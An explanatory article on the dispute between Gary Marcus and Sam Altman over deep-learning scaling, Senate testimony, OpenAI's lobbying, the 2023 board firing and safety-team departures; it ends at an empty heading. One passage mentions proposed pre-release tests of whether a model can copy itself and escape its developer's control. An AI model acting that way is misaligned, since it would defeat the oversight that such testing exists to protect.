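# Gary Marcus and Sam Altman: their dispute over OpenAI's honesty, AGI claims and governance

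## How did the quarrel between Gary Marcus and Sam Altman begin?

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist and a long-standing critic of the methods behind current artificial intelligence. Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The two have argued in public since the spring of 2022. At first they disagreed about whether the prevailing way of building AI could lead to a machine with general intelligence. After both men testified before a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, the argument widened to include Altman's honesty and how OpenAI is run.

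### The two men and their ideas

Marcus, born in 1970, studied why children say "goed" and "breaked" for his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, under the psychologist Steven Pinker. Children are unlikely to have learned "goed" from adults, so they seem to be applying a rule (add "-ed" for the past tense) too widely. In the 1980s some researchers argued that a neural network, a program that learns from examples, could make the same errors without containing any rule. In his dissertation, Marcus favored the rule-based explanation. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he argued that an account of the mind needs both networks and rules that operate on symbols.

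He has since made the same case for machines. He favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Marcus taught at New York University, where he is now professor emeritus. He founded the machine-learning company Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016, and in 2019 he started Robust.AI with the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

Altman, born in 1985, came to AI from start-ups. He left Stanford after two years and in 2005 co-founded Loopt, an app that showed people where their friends were. From 2014 to 2019 he was president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains young companies. He co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and became its chief executive in 2019. He said then that OpenAI might need more capital than any non-profit had ever raised.

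The need for money follows from a view of how AI improves. In deep learning, engineers build a neural network from many layers of simple numerical units and show it examples, while an automatic procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections (the "parameters") until the outputs fit. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text. Scaling means improving such a model by giving it more data, more parameters and more computing power. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported "scaling laws", in which the model's error in predicting text fell along a regular curve as these three quantities grew. Altman still believes in scaling. In his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, as quoted in Lockwood's notes of the same name, he wrote that deep learning "got predictably better with scale".

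Both men discuss the goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks. There is no agreed test for AGI, so it has been hard to settle who is right.

### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

Marcus argued against relying on scale in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, which the science magazine Nautilus published on 10 March 2022. He opened with a failed prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, who told a conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. Marcus replied that by 2022 not a single radiologist had lost a job to it. This is a fair criticism of Hinton's confidence, but it is weaker evidence about the technology, since Hinton had predicted how well machines would read scans and Marcus was counting jobs. Marcus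 also gave a technical reason, saying that the systems relied mostly on images and took in little of the text that describes a patient's history.

Marcus then turned to reliability. He argued that deep learning, a technique for recognising patterns, works best where rough results are enough. His phone could find an old photograph of a rabbit because it resembled pictures that people had labelled, and missing one would matter little. In a car or a hospital, an error can kill, and errors are most likely in situations unlike the training examples. Marcus described a self-driving Tesla that failed to recognise a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of the road, forcing the human driver to take over. He found similar failures in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. When he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave it a story about someone who adds a little grape juice to cranberry juice,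 the model continued the story by saying that the drinker died.

Altman enters the essay at the next step, the argument about scaling. Marcus cited a blog post of his, *Moore's Law for Everything*, as claiming that computers able to think, read legal documents and give medical advice were only a few years off. "Maybe, but maybe not," Marcus wrote, and he gave three reasons for doubt:

- The scaling laws concern the prediction of words, and a better score on that measure need not bring better comprehension.
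- They are observations about a trend, which may end. Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, held for decades and then arguably began to slow.
- Some results already looked discouraging. Research from DeepMind and elsewhere on models larger than GPT-3 had found that scaling began to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. A Google paper had found larger models more fluent but no more trustworthy.

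Only the last of the three was evidence that scaling had begun to fail, and it covered a few months of work on particular measures.

As a remedy, Marcus proposed bringing back symbols, the kind of processing used in algebra and ordinary software. Given the rule x = y + 2 and the value y = 12, a program binds 12 to y and returns 14, and it can apply the same rule to numbers it has never processed. A neural network generalises from resemblance to its examples, and Marcus thought this was why it handled unfamiliar cases poorly. He pointed to a late-2021 competition built on NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry by about three to one.

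Marcus proposed hybrids that combine symbols with neural networks, because purely symbolic systems had done badly at recognising images and speech. He argued for including symbols because much human knowledge already exists in symbolic form, deep learning still struggled with arithmetic, symbols are better suited to multi-step reasoning and to relations between parts and wholes, and it is hard to see why a neural network gives the answer it does. His examples of successful hybrids were AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, which pairs neural networks with a symbolic search through possible moves, and the protein-structure system AlphaFold2. These examples help his case, but they also stretch the meaning of "hybrid". If a network joined to a search procedure counts as one, then DeepMind, a leading deep-learning laboratory, was already building what Marcus recommended.

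The essay's text is more careful than its title. Marcus wrote that deep learning "may already" be running into limits to scaling, and he kept a place for it in any future system. The title alone could be read as a forecast that progress was about to stop, which aged badly, since GPT-4, a clear advance on GPT-3, came out a year later. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (2024), Marcus judged that the essay had been right, but said he would slightly soften the title to make clear that progress in some directions does not mean progress in all. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, a defence of the essay from early 2025, he described a key claim as being about "pure scaling" of language models, meaning making them bigger without adding new methods, which is a narrower thesis than the title's and easier to defend.

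### The "mediocre deep learning skeptic"

In April 2022 OpenAI presented DALL-E 2, which generates pictures from written descriptions. The images impressed many people and made it easy to mock Marcus's essay from the previous month, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Altman posted a jibe on Twitter, from which Marcus quotes the words "mediocre deep learning skeptic" in *Things are so desperate at OpenAI*.

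The phrase names nobody, but Marcus took himself to be the target because of the picture that went with it. In *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?* (November 2023), he set the post beside the illustration from his own essay and pointed out the likeness. The timing and the other people involved also fit his reading. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, posted a DALL-E 2 picture based on the essay's title, in which the system had garbled the lettering. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a co-winner of the Turing Award with Hinton, joined in, and was still making remarks about walls on Facebook on 7 May. Altman probably meant Marcus, but this is an inference from the picture and the circumstances.

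By Marcus's account, LeCun also objected that the title was too broad because deep learning includes much more than language models. Marcus answered that language models were the best that deep learning had produced, and that no other form of it had solved reasoning or factual accuracy either.

### Red cubes, blue cubes and a bet

Marcus replied to his critics on 9 April, addressing Altman, Brockman, LeCun and the AI researcher Joscha Bach. He told them that each had ridiculed his title, and said that the article was really about compositionality and that there would be "No AGI without it." An unofficial archive of the blog Astral Codex Ten preserves the reply on a page titled *Gary Marcus*.

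Compositionality means understanding a whole from its parts and their arrangement. "A red cube on a blue cube" and "a blue cube on a red cube" contain the same words in a different arrangement, so a system that registers only which words occur will confuse them. In the post he was defending, Marcus wrote that compositionality "*is* the wall". He complained that none of ten images matched the full description and that even "red cube" and "blue cube" on their own came out unreliably.

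The reply gave his critics something specific to test, but it described the essay selectively. The word "compositionality" does not appear in the essay. The closest passage is one item in a long list, a remark that symbols can better represent relations between parts and wholes.

The fullest answer came from Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten. In *My Bet*, published there in June 2022, he argued that Marcus kept finding errors that the next, larger model corrected. To show this, he gave a later version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed in Marcus's tests, and it got between five and seven right. He scored it at four and a half out of six on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. He expected image models to improve in the same way, and guessed that in a year or two a "DALL-E-3", much bigger but otherwise similar, would solve the problems people were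 pointing out.

Marcus accepted that the newer models gave more correct answers but denied that they had acquired any model of the world. He offered to bet that he and Davis could find plenty of failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access. Alexander declined the bet in a second post on Astral Codex Ten because he also expected them to succeed. He argued that steady improvement gives no reason to think improvement will stop short of human level. By his rough figures, GPT-2 had about a billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion, while the human brain might have the equivalent of 100 trillion, a number he called irresponsible.

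Marcus replied in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* According to the *Gary Marcus* archive page, Alexander put the chance of reaching AGI without another paradigm shift at 40%, and Marcus put it at 10%. They put the chance of reaching it without some form of symbol manipulation at 66% and 20%, respectively. Both thought it more likely than not that AGI would require another paradigm shift, but they differed most over whether it would require symbol manipulation.

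Alexander's bet was with someone else, a reader called Vitor, who thought solving the problem might be as hard as building full human-level intelligence. Under the terms in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, they would give the best available image model five prompts on 1 June 2025, with ten attempts at each. Alexander would win if at least one image was right "in every particular" for three of the five. The prompts, none of which involved cubes, asked for scenes such as an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick, or a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. DALL-E 2 got none of them right.

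In September 2022 Alexander declared victory because he thought Google's Imagen had got three of the prompts right. Imagen would not draw people, so the images showed robots instead. Readers protested, and the data-labelling company Surge AI asked ten of its workers to judge the images. They agreed that only one prompt, a cat in a top hat, had clearly succeeded. They split evenly over the llama's bell, and none of them saw a farmer in the picture that was meant to show one. Alexander withdrew his claim and waited. When Surge AI tested DALL-E 3 in January 2024, the model passed two prompts, so his guess about it was wrong.

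Late in 2024 a post on the forum LessWrong, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, gave Google's newer model, Imagen 3, four out of five, while Alexander gave it only three. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that in June 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o got all five right, each on the first try. The agreed judge, the writer Gwern, confirmed that Alexander had won.

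This counts against Vitor's forecast, and against Marcus's April 2022 post if he meant that deep learning could not get past such scenes. It is weaker evidence about scaling, because the bet set no conditions on how the winning model was built, so the effect of size can't be separated from that of new methods. It is also not relevant to most of the Nautilus essay, which was mainly about reliability and truthfulness. Alexander himself reported that GPT-4o still failed a more crowded prompt, in which a fox with lipstick, a basketball and a newspaper also had a raven on its shoulder.

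The next day, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but disputed Alexander's conclusion. He wrote that the five prompts had been public for three years and might have been in the training data, so success on them did not prove a general ability. He offered no evidence that this had happened. He also reported that GPT-4o failed four times in a row when asked for an image of five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. Marcus acknowledged that GPT-4o was markedly better than DALL-E 2, but predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

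## What did the two men tell the Senate in 2023, and why did Marcus later say he had been played?

On 16 May 2023 Altman and Marcus testified side by side before a US Senate subcommittee and agreed on most of what the senators asked. ChatGPT had been public for less than six months. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, opened the hearing with a recording of his cloned voice reading a statement that ChatGPT had written. The third witness was Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and all three were under oath.

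### How far they agreed

Altman asked for regulation in his opening statement. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he suggested that the government might license and test AI models above some threshold of capability. Senator John Kennedy later asked each witness for two or three specific reforms, and Altman gave him three:

- a new agency that would license the most capable systems and could take a licence away
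- safety standards, including tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control
- audits by independent experts.

Marcus's list was similar. He wanted a safety review, like the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of medicines, before any system reached about 100 million people. He also wanted an agency to monitor products after release, with the power to recall them, and public money for research on trustworthy AI. He said that outside scientists should take part in the reviews and that the American agency should have cabinet rank.

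Marcus had also called for an international agency for AI. When Senator Richard Durbin asked how it could get its authority, Marcus said the question was probably above his pay grade. Altman then asked to speak so he could "echo support for what Mr. Marcus said". He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent and argued that the United States could set standards for other countries because of its power over AI companies and the supply of chips.

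Only Montgomery disagreed, telling Senator Lindsey Graham that she did not think a new agency was necessary. IBM wanted rules for risky uses of AI, not for the technology itself.

Altman and Marcus differed over which systems needed attention first. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for systems approaching AGI, not for what models could do at the time. Marcus, who thought AGI might be 50 years off, was more worried about products already on sale, which could invent medical advice or shift people's political opinions. He complained that nobody outside OpenAI knew what data GPT-4 had been trained on. He said the big companies' plan amounted to "Trust us", and he doubted that anyone should, given the money at stake and OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft.

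They also differed over an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Marcus had signed it, but he told Senator Josh Hawley that he took it "spiritually, not literally" and wanted to hold back mass release without a good safety case. Altman opposed a fixed-length pause. He said audits and safety tests mattered more, though he expected OpenAI would at some point find something it did not understand and need to stop.

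The best-known exchange began when Blumenthal read out an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal wondered whether Altman had been thinking of jobs, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about jobs. Marcus later said he didn't think jobs were Altman's worst fear, and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Blumenthal invited Altman to reply, and Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", adding that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong."

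This answer was franker than his first, but still vague. Altman did not say how the harm might come about or mention extinction, although Blumenthal had just quoted him on it. Marcus did not press him again. Near the end of the hearing, Marcus, who was sitting next to Altman, volunteered for the record that Altman's "sincerity in talking about those fears" was physically apparent.

### The change of mind

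Marcus took this back in an essay for the Guardian on 3 August 2024, writing that Altman had probably played him and the Senate. On the second anniversary of the hearing, Marcus (2025) wrote in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, "I believed him at the time, but I probably shouldn't have." He now thought Altman was very good at reading a room and telling people what they wanted to hear.

Marcus gave several reasons for saying he had been played. Altman had left out financial interests when he told Kennedy that he had no equity. OpenAI had been lobbying to weaken the European Union's AI law while Altman asked Congress for regulation, and by 2025 Altman was resisting regulation in Washington too. Marcus also complained that OpenAI had pushed for free training material and an exemption from copyright law after Altman had said that the owners of creative work needed to benefit from AI.

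The copyright complaint is the weakest evidence of deceit. Altman told Senator Marsha Blackburn that creators deserved control over how others used their work. But when she asked him to commit to not training on songs without the artists' consent, he said only that OpenAI was still talking to artists about how to pay them.

### "I have no equity in OpenAI"

Altman's answer about equity came in the last seconds of Kennedy's questioning. Kennedy had asked whether Altman would be qualified to run the new agency, and Altman replied that he loved his current job. Kennedy then asked whether he made a lot of money. "No. I'm paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI," Altman said. Kennedy asked, "Really?" and Altman said yes. Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent, and Altman answered that he was doing the job because he loved it. No senator asked about indirect holdings.

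Altman had an indirect stake in OpenAI because he held an interest in Y Combinator, the start-up firm he used to run, which had invested in OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he confirmed this in court in May 2026, during the trial of a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, an early funder of the company.

In *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate*, an extract from his book, Marcus (2024) estimates that Altman's stake in OpenAI is probably worth tens of millions of dollars. OpenAI's web page about its structure said that Altman's only interest was through a Y Combinator fund that had made a small investment before he joined full-time. They could both be right, because the fund's small investment may have become worth that much as OpenAI grew.

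Marcus counts Altman's ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, as another omission. Altman was the fund's legal owner until he gave it up in 2024. This matters less to the answer he gave Kennedy, because the fund owns shares in other companies and owning it would not give him equity in OpenAI. OpenAI also said that the arrangement was temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund. His ownership is more relevant to how much control OpenAI's structure gave him.

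Altman's answer was true if "equity in OpenAI" means shares in one's own name, but it was incomplete and left a false impression. Kennedy had asked about money, and anyone listening would have concluded that Altman stood to gain nothing from the company's growth. Altman reinforced that impression by saying he did the work for love. The answer also helped him while senators were deciding how far to trust him. Senator Cory Booker later told Altman that his values were "so compelling".

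It is harder to say whether Altman meant to mislead. Marcus argues that Altman must have known about the stake, which is likely, since he had been Y Combinator's president. But he could have known about it without deciding to hide it in an unprepared reply to a passing question. Still, he didn't mention it when Kennedy asked "Really?", which gave him an easy chance to do so.

At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, challenged Altman's truthfulness because he had told the Senate nothing about indirect interests, the Mendocino Voice reports. Altman's lawyers responded in a brief, accusing Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", according to Tech Brew. This allegation, at least, had some substance, because Altman had just confirmed the indirect holding. Altman also testified that he had given OpenAI's non-profit $3.75 million at the start and had given early employees equity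 interests worth a multiple of that, according to Bloomberg Government. Those gifts support his claim that money was not his main motive, but his answer to the Senate was still incomplete.

### What OpenAI asked of lawmakers

Marcus's charge about lobbying rests on documents that Time magazine obtained from the European Commission. The EU's AI Act puts the heaviest duties, such as human oversight, on AI systems it classes as "high risk". In June 2022 three OpenAI employees told Commission officials they were worried that general-purpose systems would be given that label. That September, OpenAI sent the officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, though people could put it to high-risk uses (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*).

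OpenAI objected to a proposed amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if they produced text or images that could pass for human work. The company said the amendment would cover its models by accident, and that another part of the law, which required labels on AI-generated content, was enough. It also wanted to be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left the amendment out and gave makers of large general models a shorter list of duties.

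Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now told Time that OpenAI was in effect saying "trust us to self-regulate". He argued that the company boasted about its safety measures but rejected any proposal to make them the legal minimum. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's aim of safe AI.

The dates weaken Marcus's account slightly. He writes that the lobbying went on "even as" Altman spoke to Congress, but the paper was eight months old by then, and the last meeting Perrigo describes took place on 31 March 2023. But later in May, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, before saying it had no plans to leave. The two positions can be reconciled, since OpenAI lobbied Brussels against heavy duties on existing models, while Altman wanted Washington to require licences for future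 ones. Even so, OpenAI's argument that GPT-3 was only as risky as its uses was close to the one IBM made at the hearing, and senators who heard Altman agree with Marcus against IBM would not have guessed that OpenAI had made a similar argument.

The next test was a California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, test for catastrophic risks and hire outside auditors. OpenAI opposed it in August 2024. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author that such rules should come from the federal government, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and could drive engineers out of California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. The preference for federal law fits what Altman had told the Senate, but Congress was not close to passing anything comparable, and SB 1047 contained two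 of the three things he had asked for, testing and independent audits. OpenAI's opposition to the bill is better evidence for Marcus than its European lobbying, because the bill covered the large future models Altman had said he wanted regulated.

By 2025 OpenAI had openly changed its emphasis. In March it sent the White House proposals for a national AI plan, asking the federal government to override state AI laws and to protect companies' freedom to train on copyrighted material. In return it offered to cooperate voluntarily with the government. Its main argument was competition with China. Altman told another Senate committee in May that he would accept a single, light federal framework, but that requiring government approval before AI systems are released would be disastrous for America's lead.

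Marcus describes this as Altman trying to block regulation "at every turn". That goes too far, since Altman did ask for a federal framework, but he had reversed his position on the central point. In 2023 he had proposed licences and tests that a model must pass before release. He was already concerned about China then. When Senator Peter Welch asked him that year about the dangers of a new agency, his first worry was that it might slow American companies and let China move ahead. He later gave that worry more weight, at a time when politicians in Washington had also lost interest in regulating AI.

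In 2026 he moved again. He and other AI leaders said that they supported "pacing" the rapid advance of AI, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. In September he told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down, possibly together with other laboratories, as The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026) reports. Days later he wrote on X that competition was no excuse for recklessness, and that AI's abilities should not outrun the means of aligning and monitoring it. He added that pacing did not mean stopping, and he repeated OpenAI's support for a federal framework, according to 凤凰网科技's *奥特曼：控制AI开发不等于停止 美国竞争压力再大也不能鲁莽行事* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage. The shift would have a cost, he said in remarks carried by Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices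 Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), but the cost was worth paying to keep up confidence in American companies. He also backed independent audits and shared safety standards, writes Kumar, in *'No Reason Any Of Us Should Come To Work If...'*

In a statement on X on 30 November, Altman called for limits on how far the intelligence of future systems may exceed that of people, with the limits rising as safety methods improve. In the accompanying blog post, he called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

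An honest change of mind could explain much of this. AI was far more capable in 2026 than in 2023, and Altman had told Hawley that a time to pause might come. But the timing also fits Marcus's view that Altman adjusts his message to his audience. Altman asked for regulation when senators wanted it and played it down when they did not. He wrote his September post just after Musk and Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic, had called for a slowdown. The staff meeting came days after a researcher resigned and accused both companies of racing. To show deceit, Marcus would need evidence that Altman did not believe his 2023 testimony, and he has not produced any.

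The record to 2025 fits a more ordinary pattern. As he closed the hearing, Blumenthal told the witnesses that industries come to Congress and say "we're all in favor of rules, but not those rules". OpenAI supported regulation in general but objected to the European and Californian versions when they came up. The 2026 statements are again general, so they do not yet show a change.

### *Taming Silicon Valley*

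Marcus used Altman's answer about equity as part of a broader argument in *Taming Silicon Valley*, which MIT Press published in September 2024. The book argues that technology companies exaggerate how good their AI is and play down the need to regulate it. In an extract published by Fortune, Marcus says the companies make large promises that nobody checks later. He says they also release videos that suggest more than the product can do, such as OpenAI's 2019 film of a robot hand solving a Rubik's Cube, in which the cube had sensors inside and earlier software had worked out the moves. According to Marcus, they warn politicians that China will get ahead, and they dismiss harms such as AI-written misinformation until they occur.

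Marcus treats Altman as skilled at publicity. OpenAI had said that its board would decide when it had achieved AGI, and Marcus calls this a "master stroke" of publicity because it implied that AGI was coming soon and that OpenAI would get there first. He objects that whether a company has achieved AGI is a scientific question, not one for its directors. He also unfairly cites a Reddit comment in which Altman wrote that OpenAI had achieved AGI internally, though Altman had edited the comment to say that he was joking.

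The book is also more critical of talk of catastrophe than Marcus was at the hearing, where he prompted Altman to say what he feared most. Marcus now argues that warnings of extinction make the companies' products sound more powerful and draw attention away from present harms. He notes that none of the technology leaders who signed such a warning in May 2023 seemed to have slowed down. Checking whether they slowed down was a reasonable test of sincerity, and it makes the promises of 2026 worth watching. But their apparent failure to do so does not show that the warnings were false or that the people who gave them did not believe them.

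Marcus explained his remedies in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, an interview with Hendrix (2024). The most important is a federal agency for AI, which both men had backed in 2023. He argued that Congress cannot write a new law for every model, just as senators do not read the trial data for each new drug. He also wanted companies to disclose their training data and to weigh a system's risks against its benefits before releasing it widely. His other proposals cover privacy and liability for harm.

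Some of Marcus's remedies depend on his scientific views. He thinks investors have put nearly all their money into scaling one unreliable kind of AI, so he wants the government to fund research on alternatives and offer tax incentives for AI that benefits society. He also proposed a boycott of generative AI companies that do not pay artists and writers. If everyone stopped using such products for six months, he said, the companies would have to improve them. Someone who thinks scaling works will see less need for the research funding, but the case for testing, disclosure and liability does not depend on whether scaling works.

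Marcus told Hendrix that he expected OpenAI to become a surveillance company, because it had put Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, on its board and because Altman had invested in a maker of webcams. He called this a guess, and those two facts support it only weakly.

Reviewers disagreed about the book. The New York Review of Books called it a "short but mighty broadside". Michael Rosen, a lawyer at the American Enterprise Institute, found it one-sided in his Washington Free Beacon review, *AI in the Crosshairs*. He argued that the people who build AI systems cause many of the faults Marcus describes and can fix them. For example, Google's Gemini drew black Founding Fathers because its programmers had given it a bad instruction, and Google corrected it. Rosen preferred enforceable standards set by industry associations to new agencies. He also thought Marcus had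 misread the companies' motives, arguing that the largest ones want regulation because it keeps out smaller competitors.

Marcus himself had warned at the Senate hearing that heavy rules might leave only the big companies able to comply. Rosen's alternative would give the companies a large say in the standards that bind them, the same weakness Leufer saw in OpenAI's European paper.

Another critic, Jewell, attacked the book's politics in *Book Commentary*, published by The Arts Fuse, writing that the regulations Marcus wants would "only end up further disenfranchising the masses". Jewell argues that most people have grown used to pirated media and to giving up their privacy for convenience, so an appeal to protect intellectual property will not move them, and the resulting laws will serve those who already own the most. Jewell disputes Marcus's chances more than his diagnosis, and Marcus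 had partly conceded the point when he told Hendrix that he was "not super optimistic" and had not written the book assuming he would win.

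## What do OpenAI's board crisis, safety departures and restructuring show about Marcus's charges?

In November 2023, six months after the Senate hearing, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and questioned his honesty. Until then Marcus had mostly attacked the company's technology and publicity. Afterward he also argued that Altman could not be trusted and that nobody at OpenAI could restrain him.

### A non-profit in control of a company

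OpenAI was purely a non-profit until 2019, when Altman set up a commercial arm that could take investors' money but capped their profits. The non-profit's board governed the commercial arm. Most of the directors were independent and held no shares, and the board's job was to see that AGI benefited humanity, even if investors earned less.

Altman presented the arrangement as a safeguard against himself. He told Bloomberg in the summer of 2023 that "no one person should be trusted here" and that it was important that the board could fire him (Mollman, 2023, *OpenAI investors’ race to reinstate Sam Altman*). But Jeremy Kahn of Fortune called the structure "basically a time bomb". OpenAI relied on one investor, Microsoft, for most of its money and computing power.

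### "Not consistently candid"

The board fired Altman on 17 November 2023. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job, but gave no examples. Within days, 745 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft had offered to match their pay. They included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman. Altman returned as chief executive on 22 November, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

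Marcus predicted this on 19 November, when he wrote that he felt "sick to his stomach" because employees and investors with money at stake were about to overrule a board that had none. He added, "The tail thus appears to have wagged the dog." His longer-term forecast was less accurate. In an interview on the day of Altman's return, The Spectator Australia's *‘OpenAI is likely to fail now’* (2023), he called the mixture of non-profit and company a "failed experiment" and said OpenAI would probably fail, but it has since grown enormously.

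In early December Marcus defended the board at greater length. He admitted that he had half believed the popular story of a bungled coup, but he now thought the directors had told the truth. He reasoned that Altman would not have given up his board seat or agreed to an investigation if their complaint had been baseless. This is a weak argument, since Altman might have accepted both to get his job back. Marcus's better evidence was Altman's indirect stake in OpenAI, which Altman had left out of his Senate testimony, and OpenAI's agreement to buy $51 million worth of chips from Rain, a start-up in which Altman had invested.

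The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. After reviewing more than 30,000 documents, the lawyers concluded that the old board had stated its reasons accurately, and that it had acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not because of worries about product safety or finances. But they found that the directors had acted hastily, without holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board took these findings as grounds for full confidence in him. Altman apologised for how he had handled a dispute with one former director.

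The summary does not settle whether Altman misled anyone. The former directors could have given their real reasons for firing him and still been mistaken about him. Outsiders also can't check the lawyers' work because, according to Tech Brew's account of a later New Yorker investigation, the lawyers produced no written report.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, gave examples in a May 2024 podcast interview. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, did not dispute her examples, but answered that the review had ruled out safety as the reason for the dismissal and that nearly all the staff had wanted Altman back.

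Sutskever's account came out in 2025, when he testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit. In 2023 he had written a long memo for the independent directors, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He testified that much of the material had come from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of the claims with the people involved. The memo is therefore weaker evidence of particular lies, but it shows that two of Altman's most senior colleagues distrusted him.

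In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker on this memo and on older notes by Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before he founded Anthropic. They described the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Sutskever and Amodei now run companies that compete with OpenAI, which is a reason for caution, but they wrote the documents while they worked at OpenAI.

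In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Marcus said the investigation vindicated concerns "first raised here", in his newsletter. He was early, but the board had raised them before him, and his own December 2023 defence of the board began with its words. He has a good case on the substance. Several people who worked closely with Altman, in different years and different jobs, have said he misled them. The public evidence is still mostly their accounts, and it supports the board's phrase better than Marcus's stronger claim that Altman can't be trusted at all.

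### The safety team and its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, led the team. Both resigned in the same week of May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other groups.

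Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it anything close to 20%.

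The episode is strong evidence that OpenAI did not keep a specific safety promise, but weaker evidence about what Altman intended when the company made it. OpenAI could have said that the four years had barely begun, but it had closed the team that was supposed to receive the rest of the promised computing power. It had also never explained how it would measure the 20%.

A more direct test of his candour came the same week. Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for some were worth millions of dollars. Altman apologised publicly and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that the clause should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company papers from April 2023 that gave OpenAI the power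 to take back shares and bore Altman's signature. OpenAI released former employees from the promise.

Altman's denial may be true, because busy executives sign papers they have not read closely. If so, he failed to notice a threat his company was using to keep its critics quiet. The terms also affect the rest of the evidence, because they gave former staff a strong financial reason not to speak about OpenAI before May 2024.

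Marcus had complained in his Spectator interview that OpenAI's recent work had "mostly been about shipping products" and that the company was not doing a great job of containing AI's risks. Six months later Leike made the same complaint from the inside. In an August 2024 Guardian essay, Marcus cited the departures and the missing computing power as signs that OpenAI did not mean what it said about safety.

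This goes further than Leike, who said that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time. People can disagree about priorities in good faith. Tech Brew reports that Altman later told the New Yorker that his "vibes" were out of step with much of traditional AI-safety work. He may think that companies learn to make AI safe mainly by releasing it and fixing what goes wrong, an approach OpenAI has long defended. If so, he was sincere about safety in general, but OpenAI should not have promised a fifth of its computing power to a kind of research he valued less.

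### The restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

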